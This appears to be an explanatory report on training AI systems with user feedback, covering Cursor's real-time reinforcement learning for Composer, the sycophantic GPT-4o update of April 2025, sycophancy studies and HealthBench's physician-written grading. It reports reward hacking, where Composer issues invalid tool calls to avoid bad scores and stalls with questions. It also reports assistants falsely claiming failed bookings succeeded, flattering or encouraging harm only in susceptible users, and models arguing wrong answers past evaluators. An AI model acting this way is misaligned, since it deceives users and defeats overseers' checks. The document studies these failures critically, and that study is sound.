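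When asked to encrypt text, 21% of participants with the assistant wrote a secure solution, compared with 43% of those without it. When asked to add a record to a database, 36% of the assisted group wrote code that let an attacker insert commands, compared with 7% of the control group. The assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks the researchers analysed, and results on the fifth were mixed. But on every task, the assisted group rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs.

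One participant asked for code to sign a message and got code that was missing a library import. The participant saw the error message, added the import, wrote tests that passed and submitted the code, which was still insecure. A usage log would have recorded an accepted suggestion with one small edit, followed by a successful run.

Persistence would have been a misleading signal of security here. Perry and colleagues compared each final answer with the closest output from the assistant and found that 87% of the secure answers contained significant edits. A developer who trained the assistant to produce code that users leave alone would have counted many of these edited outputs as failures and code like the insecure signature as a success.

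The size of the effect is uncertain. When the researchers controlled for participants' background, the difference over all tasks just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) compares the result with an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, in which programmers with an assistant introduced only about 10% more security bugs in C, and a replication in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.5% to 27.3%. Codex is long obsolete, so its error rates don't describe current assistants. Whichever model developers use, though, the fact that they accept code or leave it unchanged can't reveal faults they aren't looking for.

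### Cursor's five-hour loop

The signals discussed so far have been used only to measure assistants. Cursor, whose editor METR supplied to its developers, also trains on them. Its coding model, Composer, takes a request in plain language, reads the project's files, runs commands and edits the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company uses its customers' responses as a reward for reinforcement learning.

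Composer gets most of its training in simulated coding sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards in these sessions for code that is correct, brief and in line with good engineering practice, with further rewards for style and communication. A simulation can reproduce the computer well, but it is much harder to reproduce the user, who gives instructions, changes their mind and decides whether the result is acceptable. The live loop is meant to fill this gap by involving real users.

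Each round starts with a version of Composer that customers are using. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from their sessions, turns what the users did into rewards, and trains the model on them. It then runs the new version through a set of tests, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version. The round takes about five hours.

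The speed matters because training works best on *on-policy* data, which comes from the model being trained. Feedback on last month's Composer concerns behaviour that today's version may no longer show, and using it raises the risk of over-optimisation. Even fresh data is noisy, so each round of training needs a very large batch.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by randomly assigning them to users. Agent edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no baselines, sample sizes or margins of error. Both user measures are close to what the training rewards, so the comparison shows that training moved those signals in the intended direction on real users. The published figures don't show whether the code had fewer bugs.

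The tests before release don't depend on users, but they can miss a gradual decline when releases are frequent. One release every five hours produces up to 144 versions a month. If each scored a tenth of a point lower than the one before, no single drop would look significant, but the model would lose about 14 points over the month. Comparing each version with a fixed older one would catch this decline, whereas comparing it only with the latest release might not.

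### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer twice learned to exploit flaws in its reward. To read a file or run a command, it has to issue a *tool call*, an instruction in a fixed format that the editor's software carries out. Cursor originally threw away training examples with an invalid call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for them.

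Simple invented values show why this paid. Let an edit that the user keeps earn +1 and a rejected edit −1, and let a discarded example count as 0. If the chance that the user keeps the edit is $p$, the expected reward for trying is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p)\times(-1) = 2p - 1.$$

This is negative when $p$ is less than one half, so dodging then has a higher expected reward than trying. This can happen without the model planning it. Training makes failed attempts less likely but never makes broken calls less likely, so broken calls gradually replace real attempts on hard tasks.

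Suppose 100 requests come in, 60 easy and 40 hard. Users keep 90% of Composer's edits on the easy requests and 30% on the hard ones.

| | Composer tries everything | Composer dodges the hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that users keep | 66 | 54 |
| Edits that users reject | 34 | 6 |
| Total reward | 32 | 48 |
| Share of edits that users keep | 66% | 90% |

The reward rises by half, but users get twelve fewer edits that they want. The share of edits that persist also rises sharply, as it would for any assistant that gives up early. A figure like Cursor's 2.28% is therefore more informative if it measures kept edits per request rather than per edit made, and Jackson and colleagues don't specify which it measures.

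Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If each broken call scored −1, using them to avoid the forty hard requests would reduce the total reward to 8, compared with 32 for attempting those requests. An attempt with any chance of success would then have a higher expected reward than a broken call.

The second fault was harder to repair because the behaviour was sometimes right. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Staff noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise that share.

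A flat penalty of −1 would have stopped the useful questions along with the needless ones. One alternative is to score a question by the edit that eventually follows it. With the same invented values, if the user's answer raises the chance of a kept edit from 30% to 80%, the expected reward rises from −0.4 to +0.6, so asking is worthwhile. If the answer adds nothing, the expected reward stays at −0.4, and a small penalty for each question makes asking worse than editing without asking. Jackson and colleagues don't describe the change they made, so it may have worked quite differently.

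Cursor reports that Composer 2 also developed unexpected habits during simulated training, such as leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments or doing everything through the terminal. Cursor says the team added rewards to discourage such habits as it found them.

### Which cheating do users expose?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any step from data collection to reward can contain a fault, but they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward accurately captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition.

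That last claim is true, but its condition did not hold in either of Cursor's own cases. The reward had failed to capture what users wanted, and training pushed the model to exploit that failure. Users who got a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor had discarded those examples, along with whatever the users did next. Usage data did reveal the problem with clarifying questions, but only because Cursor was also tracking how often Composer edited code, a measure separate from the reward.

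The argument for usage data is strongest for faults that users notice quickly and react to in a way the system records. Users will complain if an assistant edits the wrong file or leaves a program that won't start, even if no simulation anticipated the mistake. This is an advantage over a fixed benchmark. The argument also applies to matters of taste, such as how much an assistant should change without asking, because users are the best judges of these.

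The short observation period is another limit. Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a quick fix survives the first hour 95% of the time but causes a serious bug within a month 20% of the time, while a careful fix survives the first hour 90% of the time and causes a bug 2% of the time. With +1 for survival and −1 for rejection, the quick fix earns 0.90 on average and the careful one 0.80, so training will favor the quick fix. Waiting a month would reverse the preference, but by then the feedback would concern a model up to 144 versions old.

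Jackson and colleagues expect the wait to grow anyway. As agents take on longer jobs in the background, users will respond every few hours or less often, and will judge finished work instead of single edits. Such feedback is scarcer but better informed. It still won't reveal security holes like those Perry's participants left, because they had reviewed their finished work and believed it was safe. Training could make this worse if it affects coding agents as it did the small models that Wen and colleagues trained on human approval. Those models' wrong programs became more likely to pass inspection.

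### A small model that learned from its users every night

Cursor has millions of interactions and a team to monitor the metrics. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied training without either. He used language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Each day a model attempted thirty tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt in words. Overnight, the model trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp varied the judge across 127 runs, most of which lasted from two weeks to a year.

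The first tasks came from WebShop, a simulated online store in which the model has to find and buy a product that fits a request. These are the average scores out of 100 on held-out shopping tasks after 14 days, for the 0.6-billion-parameter model:

| What decided which attempts to learn from | Score |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's explicit verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model's own judgment | 27 |
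| The model's own judgment after hearing the user | 23 |
| Nothing (no training) | 14 |

User verdicts helped, bringing three of the five runs close to the result with true outcomes, though the other two barely improved. The verdicts were rare, with at most seven accepted attempts per run in two weeks, but none of the accepted attempts was a failure. Models that judged themselves averaged 55 after a week if they hadn't heard the user and 45 if they had. They then lost much of the gain. In a year-long test, self-judging models that heard their users were back at their starting level within 14 days and ended the year at 5. A single run trained on true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 from the second week to the end.

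Those first users reacted plainly. Kongsilp then simulated users who behaved more like people. Some thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left without buying anything. A separate small model, which was never shown the shopping tasks and couldn't be changed by training, classified which reactions meant success. In three of five runs, it misclassified one to three of these polite farewells as approval on the first night. The assistants in those runs fell to a score of 3 or below the next day and never recovered, because they had learned to stop buying. The other two runs reached 55 and 57.

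The next version of the reader first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict and ignored it if not. It misread 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as success, down from 15.8%. Four of five runs then scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by runs trained on true outcomes. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of the attempts they had learned from were real successes. The strict reader accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about twenty in the true-outcome runs. This scarcity might explain the decline, but Kongsilp didn't test that by limiting the true-outcome runs to two examples a day, and he leaves the cause open.

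Interpreting users' reactions more accurately helps only so far, because users can't always tell whether the work was done. In a second benchmark, τ²-bench, the model plays a customer-service agent that changes bookings and orders in a database the customer can't see. Customers sincerely thanked the model for work it had not done. The reader judging the conversations understood the customers correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate on test tasks fell from 23% to 4% in thirty days. On airline requests, which it had practised, its success rate fell from 25% to 2%, while training on true outcomes raised the same kind of model's rate from 28% to 35%.

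All the users were simulated, most settings had only three to five runs, and the shopping skill was crude. In WebShop, the models learned or lost almost nothing except whether to complete the purchase, which helps explain how one bad night could ruin a run. A larger model with thousands of users would average out a few misread farewells, but not the failures that customers thanked it for, because the customers as a group lacked the information to recognize them.

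Checking outcomes against the database fixed that problem, but the larger model's overall success rate on τ²-bench still dropped from 23% to 13%. The model succeeded most often at airline requests, so nearly three-quarters of its training examples came from them. It improved on those requests, but fell from 11% to 6% on retail requests and from 32% to 10% on telecom requests, which it was never trained on. With three runs and small tests, the retail change could be noise, and Kongsilp ran no untrained model alongside for comparison. Still, a signal that is right about every output can leave a model worse overall if it comes mostly from tasks the model already does well.

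## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was so sycophantic that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, quotes chief executive Sam Altman's admission that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying". Kongsilp found a related problem in a much smaller model, using simulated customers. They thanked the assistant for work it had not done, and training on their thanks made it worse at that work.

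*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users when accuracy or good advice requires otherwise. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced their negative emotions.

### What OpenAI changed and what it tested

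OpenAI updates GPT-4o by testing many small changes to its training separately and then combining them in one model. The last stage of training is reinforcement learning with several rewards, based on such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each reward affects how the model behaves.

The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the model more sycophantic still, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

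Two changes can pass separate tests but fail together, as in this invented example. A model can give a candid answer, which scores 8 on the primary reward and 5 on the thumbs reward, or a flattering answer, which scores 6 and 8. Better memory then lets the model tailor its flattery to the user, raising the flattering answer's thumbs score to 10. When OpenAI uses the thumbs reward, that reward makes up 30% of the total.

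| Changes in the update | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Better memory only | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Thumbs reward only | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Both | 7.1 | 7.2 |

The changes reward flattery only in combination. OpenAI has not published its actual scores or weights in either of its accounts of the incident, so the changes may have interacted differently.

Before a release, OpenAI runs the model on fixed sets of test questions and checks its safety, mostly against malicious users. Experienced model designers also spend time talking to it in what staff call "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns with those for the old version.

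The fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it.

The A/B test was poor evidence against the testers' doubts because it measured something close to what the training had rewarded, in this case thumbs ratings. Cursor's comparison of Composer versions had the same problem. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

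Staff may have objected more strongly than OpenAI's account suggests. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to the investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about a model too eager to validate users and keep them talking, but lost the argument when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

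OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### Was it the thumbs?

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it published no test that isolates the effect of the thumbs reward. Such a test would involve training the same update again without that reward and comparing the sycophancy of the two models. Even then, the cause might be less simple than the popular account suggests. In the invented example, removing either change restores the candid answer, so neither is the sole cause. Testing every combination of three changes would require eight models.

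OpenAI's two accounts also differ on how new its use of thumbs ratings was. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the ratings as a regular part of how the company teaches its models. The later account says the April update introduced an additional reward based on them. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way or given them less weight.

Warning signs also appeared before the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, describes a wave of emails that Altman and other leaders received in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These people's conversations with ChatGPT took place before the April update, so the reward used in that update can't explain them.

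Meta's experiment with hearts comes closer to isolating the effect of rewarding approval, because it randomly assigned users to three versions of a chatbot that gave the heart reward different weights. When Han and colleagues read the responses, the most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. They weren't measuring sycophancy, but their result makes it plausible that a reward for approval could change a chatbot's personality without memory or fresher data.

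After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. OpenAI did not commit in either account to dropping thumbs ratings as a reward. In the first, it said it would change its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That would help if users came to regret being flattered, but much less if flattery kept them satisfied.

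### How people rate an AI that takes their side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that across 11 models from several companies, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then tested how people respond to such flattery in three experiments with 2,405 participants.

An earlier version of the research, published under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), had 1,604 participants in two experiments. The researchers also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The GPT-4o version tested dated from November 2024, so the problem existed before OpenAI's April update.

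In the first experiment, 804 people read one of four such conflicts and imagined themselves as the poster. They then saw either GPT-4o's original reply, which took the poster's side, or a reply rewritten in the same style to agree with the community. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the AI to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Participants answered mostly on seven-point scales, and the table shows how the average differed for those who got the agreeable AI:

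| Participants' answers | Written conflict | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the AI's response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

People gave higher ratings to the AI that left them less willing to apologise or make amends. The difference was only about half a point on the scale, but a company comparing versions across thousands of users would easily detect it and prefer the agreeable version.

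The first experiment is the better evidence that people approve of bad advice, because outsiders had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A Reddit vote is still much weaker evidence than an expert label. In the second experiment, the researchers asked participants for ambiguous conflicts from their own lives and nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to back down. The comparison AI had also been told to find their behaviour unacceptable, so the experiment compares agreement with condemnation and can't show how a balanced adviser would have scored.

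Participants in the 2026 study did not seem to notice that the agreeable AI was biased. They rated both kinds of AI as equally objective, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). One reason may be that the models seldom told users outright that they were right, and expressed approval in neutral, academic language. The Decoder reports that the effect was no weaker when the AI used a machine-like tone or when the researchers told participants that an AI had written the response. Developers therefore can't count on users to discount flattery when they rate an answer.

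These results also cast doubt on long-term satisfaction as a remedy. Participants said they were more likely to return to the agreeable AI, so a company that rewarded return visits could strengthen the behaviour it wanted to remove. But the study recorded intentions after a single session, and people might change their minds once they saw how the advice had affected a friendship. To find out, a developer would have to ask them later how the conflict had turned out, because counting return visits wouldn't show this.

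### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Wen and colleagues used reading and programming tasks, which have correct answers to compare with the ratings, as personal advice rarely does. After they trained models on imitated human approval, evaluators accepted more wrong answers and became worse judges overall. In one reading set-up, the share of wrong verdicts rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. Each question had two possible answers, so the evaluators did worse than if they had guessed.

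The evaluators were as careful after the models were trained as before. The reading evaluators used their full three minutes both times, and the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues found that the trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The programming model had been rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. It wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which its wrong programs often passed.

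*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, identifies serious problems with this experiment. The training code cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, this made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward model that scored the answers received none of the story, so it could reward arguments that sounded right but could not check whether they were correct.

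Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the reading set-ups with the full stories and a newer model that reasoned step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they removed the text again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must therefore have mattered too, although they attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text.

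Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They argue that many companies shorten texts to save computing power, and that the team hid the story from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long document either. The original paper mentioned neither point and presented the training as standard practice.

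The critics didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators, so it is still true that people approved more wrong answers from those particular models. But the reported effects are probably much larger than careful training would produce. The experiment is more relevant to thumbs ratings than to paid evaluation, because a chatbot's users often lack the material they need to check an answer, just as the reward model did. Chandna and colleagues similarly doubt this evidence about paid evaluators, but accept that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people.

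### Flattering only the users who fall for it

User feedback also differs from paid evaluation because the model has information about the person who will rate it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied how a model might use that information. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users. After each batch of conversations, they trained the model towards responses that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down, then ran the next batch.

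In one scenario, users asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to rate the assistant badly if it mentioned the error, and it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as using drugs, and the assistant learned to encourage them. Both behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

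It would be unrealistic to assume that every user rewards such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the second scenario susceptible to it. The assistant learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Some invented approval rates show why training favours this:

| How the assistant behaves | Approval from ordinary users (98%) | Approval from susceptible users (2%) | Overall approval |
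|---|---|---|---|
| Candid with everyone | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Flatters everyone | 30% | 90% | 31.2% |
| Flatters only susceptible users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

When 2% of users are susceptible to flattery, a model gets the highest approval by flattering only them, and the other 98% see no change. A reviewer who read fifty random conversations would have a 36% chance ($0.98^{50}$) of seeing no susceptible users. Published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the change in the experiment, where the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original.

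Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training data changed the behaviour little, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the data, but it improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which helped in some scenarios. In the booking scenario it stopped the lies, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge was good at spotting open encouragement of harm but often missed subtler kinds.

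These results came from simulated users, and the researchers acknowledge that one of their four scenarios was unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small compared with a commercial chatbot. The GPT-4o update later showed that a deployed model can become broadly sycophantic after training that includes user ratings, but OpenAI's accounts don't describe any targeting of susceptible users. OpenAI reversed that update within days because so many people noticed its faults, and a model that flattered only one user in fifty could stay in service much longer.

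### What complaints are good for

Early usage and users' reactions also helped OpenAI to recognise, within two days of launching the update, a problem that its tests had missed. OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since users may give it for a good answer or for a pleasing one. Complaints are therefore probably more reliable than praise, although the simulated customers who punished an assistant for admitting an error show that people can also complain about honesty.

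Written complaints can also show what was wrong. Liu and colleagues looked for them in two public collections of chatbot conversations: WildChat, where people used a free chatbot for everyday tasks, and LMSYS, where they mostly came to compare models. They sorted the complaints by whether the user rephrased the request, said that the answer was wrong, explained how to correct it, or asked for something that was missing.

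Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses in both collections and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere. Most complaints seem to have been about the quality of the answer. This reduces the worry that users complain mainly about refusals, in which case training on complaints would teach a model to refuse less.

Finding the complaints automatically was difficult. On conversations that the researchers had labelled message by message, GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Training data gathered this way would therefore contain many errors.

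The researchers used the detected feedback to train two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, in several ways. The simplest method encouraged answers that users had praised and discouraged those they had criticised. In the others, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers for the small models to imitate. It answered either random messages or messages that had led to a complaint, and in the last version it could also read the complaint. GPT-4 then graded the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on 500 longer and more complex questions from WildBench. These are the scores after training on WildChat conversations:

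| Training data | Vicuna, short questions | Vicuna, complex questions | Mistral, short questions | Mistral, complex questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Original answers with praise or criticism | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random messages | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users had complained | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers that used the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

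Using the complaint worked best on short questions, but on complex questions it did worse than answering random messages and left Vicuna below its starting score. Much of the improvement elsewhere came from imitating a stronger model, which requires no user feedback. Results with the LMSYS conversations were similar, except that Mistral didn't benefit from the complaints even on short questions.

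Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions already say clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. One user's complaint can also be a poor guide to what the next user needs. If someone complains that a recipe contains nuts, the improved answer leaves them out, and a model trained on that answer may start leaving them out for everyone.

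The grading may also have hidden some of the benefit. In a separate test on LMSYS conversations, a reward model compared GPT-4o-mini's fresh answer to the original question with its answer informed by the user's complaint. The reward model preferred the informed answer only 19% of the time when given the question alone, but 48% of the time when also given the complaint. Without information about what the user wanted, an evaluator can penalize an answer for providing it. Even when the reward model had the complaint, however, the informed answer did no better than the fresh one.

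## HealthBench: physicians' judgments turned into an automated grader

Liu and colleagues' reward model often changed its verdict when it was given the user's complaint. HealthBench, OpenAI's May 2025 test of medical answers, gives its grader that kind of information in advance. For each of its 5,000 health conversations, physicians listed what a good answer should include or avoid, and a language model checks new answers against the list.

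OpenAI worked on HealthBench with 262 physicians who practise across 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some of the conversations came from language models and some from people trying to make a model fail, and that OpenAI selected them for difficulty. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation.

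### From criteria to a score

Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections earns 7 points in one conversation, and recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one costs 8 in another. The grader, GPT-4.1, reads the conversation, the new answer and a single criterion, writes a short explanation and returns true or false. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must satisfy all of them, although it needn't include every example that follows "such as". For a negative criterion, "true" means that the answer made the mistake. The score for one conversation is

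$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points of all criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive points available}}.$$

The criteria below come from a HealthBench conversation about leg cramps. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) describes them as part of a project to adapt 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. Only some of the criteria are shown. The answer being graded is invented. It mentions electrolytes and tells the user to see a doctor if the cramps persist, but doesn't mention blood clots.

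| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Lists electrolyte imbalance as a possible cause | +5 | Yes |
| Advises medical care within days if cramps are severe and persistent | +9 | Yes |
| Advises immediate care for severe pain or signs of a blood clot | +10 | No |
| Fails to advise medical care within days | −9 | No |
| Fails to advise immediate care | −10 | Yes |
| Recommends applying cold | −7 | No |

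The answer earns 5 + 9 − 10 = 4 of the 24 positive points, or 17%. If it had also recommended cold, it would have scored −13%. A single conversation can score below zero, but OpenAI averages the scores over all conversations and limits the result to between 0 and 100%.

This answer lost twenty points for leaving out the warning about clots, because it missed a reward of ten and also received a penalty of ten. The Japanese reviewers deleted both "fails to" criteria as duplicates. Without them, the same answer scores 14 out of 24, or 58%.

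Awarding points for each item mentioned can also favour long answers. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes how HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor based on clinicians' real chats, adjusts for response length before averaging the grades.

### What the criteria add to the grader

Physicians write criteria that can be applied to answers that don't exist yet. To grade an answer about leg cramps, the grader only has to check whether the answer contains the advice a physician wrote down, not work out the right advice itself. This makes expert knowledge cheap to reuse. Hisada's team paid physicians about 11,000 yen per conversation to adapt and review the material, while one of its two graders cost less than a tenth of a US cent per verdict.

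Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Does the Citation Matter?* that specific criteria help. They used HealthBench's criteria and GPT-4.1 to grade AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Some questions had a general criterion that the answer should contain no factually incorrect information, and 93.4% of the overviews passed it. For 2,065 questions, physicians had also named a particular false or harmful claim to avoid. The overview made such a claim in 22.2% of these cases, and in 28% of those where it had passed the general check.

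GPT-4.1 made both sets of judgments, so some of the 28% may be false alarms. But most of the gap probably exists because GPT-4.1 misses medical errors unless it is told what to look for. The same weakness would affect errors that no physician anticipated.

### Checking the grader against physicians

OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 against 60,896 judgments by 186 of the physicians. For each judgment, a physician decided whether one answer met one criterion, and the judgments cover 29,511 answer-criterion pairs. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) later analysed these data in detail in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*.

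The measure of agreement is *macro-F1*. For the verdict "met", F1 is

$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the cases that both the grader and the physician marked as met, $FP$ those that only the grader did, and $FN$ those that only the physician did. Macro-F1 averages this figure with the equivalent one for "not met". Plain accuracy would be misleading because physicians marked 77% of cases as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time. Its macro-F1 would be only 0.435.

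GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 as the grader. Agreement between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme. OpenAI concluded that its grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

Two later checks on parts of the same data differed on whether model graders scored above or below physicians. In a random sample of 3,000 judgments, Agnoli and colleagues found a score of 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 between physicians. In 52 conversations with 852 physician judgments, Hisada and colleagues found scores of 0.667 to 0.674 for their English-language graders and 0.728 between physicians. The second sample is small, but it shows that a developer who changes the grader or the mix of conversations can't assume that OpenAI's result still holds.

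OpenAI's check also covered only 34 criteria, all shared by many conversations. Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, and no physician judged whether GPT-4.1 applied those correctly. The grader may well do better on them, since *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports that different graders agreed far more often on criteria written for one question than on shared ones. But graders can agree on a wrong verdict, so their agreement doesn't replace a check against physicians.

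### Same agreement, different scores

Macro-F1 doesn't show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient. In an invented example, two graders each judge 100 cases, 77 of which physicians have marked as met.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Met criteria that it marks as met | 66 of 77 | 59 of 77 |
| Unmet criteria that it marks as met | 10 of 23 | 6 of 23 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| All criteria that it marks as met | 76 | 65 |

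Both graders match HealthBench's published agreement, but A's total is almost exactly right while B's is 12 points too low. To correct a score, a developer therefore needs the true-positive and false-positive rates separately.

Real graders with similar macro-F1 can also differ in strictness. Hisada and colleagues compared nine grader set-ups with physicians' agreed verdicts. Qwen3.8-27B with medium reasoning and Claude Sonnet 5.5 without reasoning had almost the same macro-F1 (0.825 and 0.824), but Qwen scored answers 8 percentage points below the physicians on average, and Sonnet scored them 19 points below. All nine set-ups were stricter than the physicians. *MedRealMM* (2026), which describes a Chinese benchmark, also suggests that physicians award positive criteria more readily than model judges do.

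A strict grader can still rank models correctly if it is equally strict with all of them. *MedPsy* (2026), a paper on a family of small medical models, graded HealthBench answers with three different models. The scores varied with the grader, but the released models stayed in the same order. When a grader is consistent in this way, a developer can use it to choose between models, but shouldn't treat its score as the share of criteria that physicians would say were met.

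### What disagreement among physicians hides

In HealthBench's check, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Nearly all cases had exactly two physicians, so we can work out what equal agreement means.

In 1,000 cases, the two physicians would agree on 775 and split on 225. Any verdict a judge gives on a split case matches one physician and contradicts the other, so it gets half credit. Even a judge that matched every verdict the physicians shared would therefore agree with them only 89% of the time (775 + 112.5 out of 1,000).

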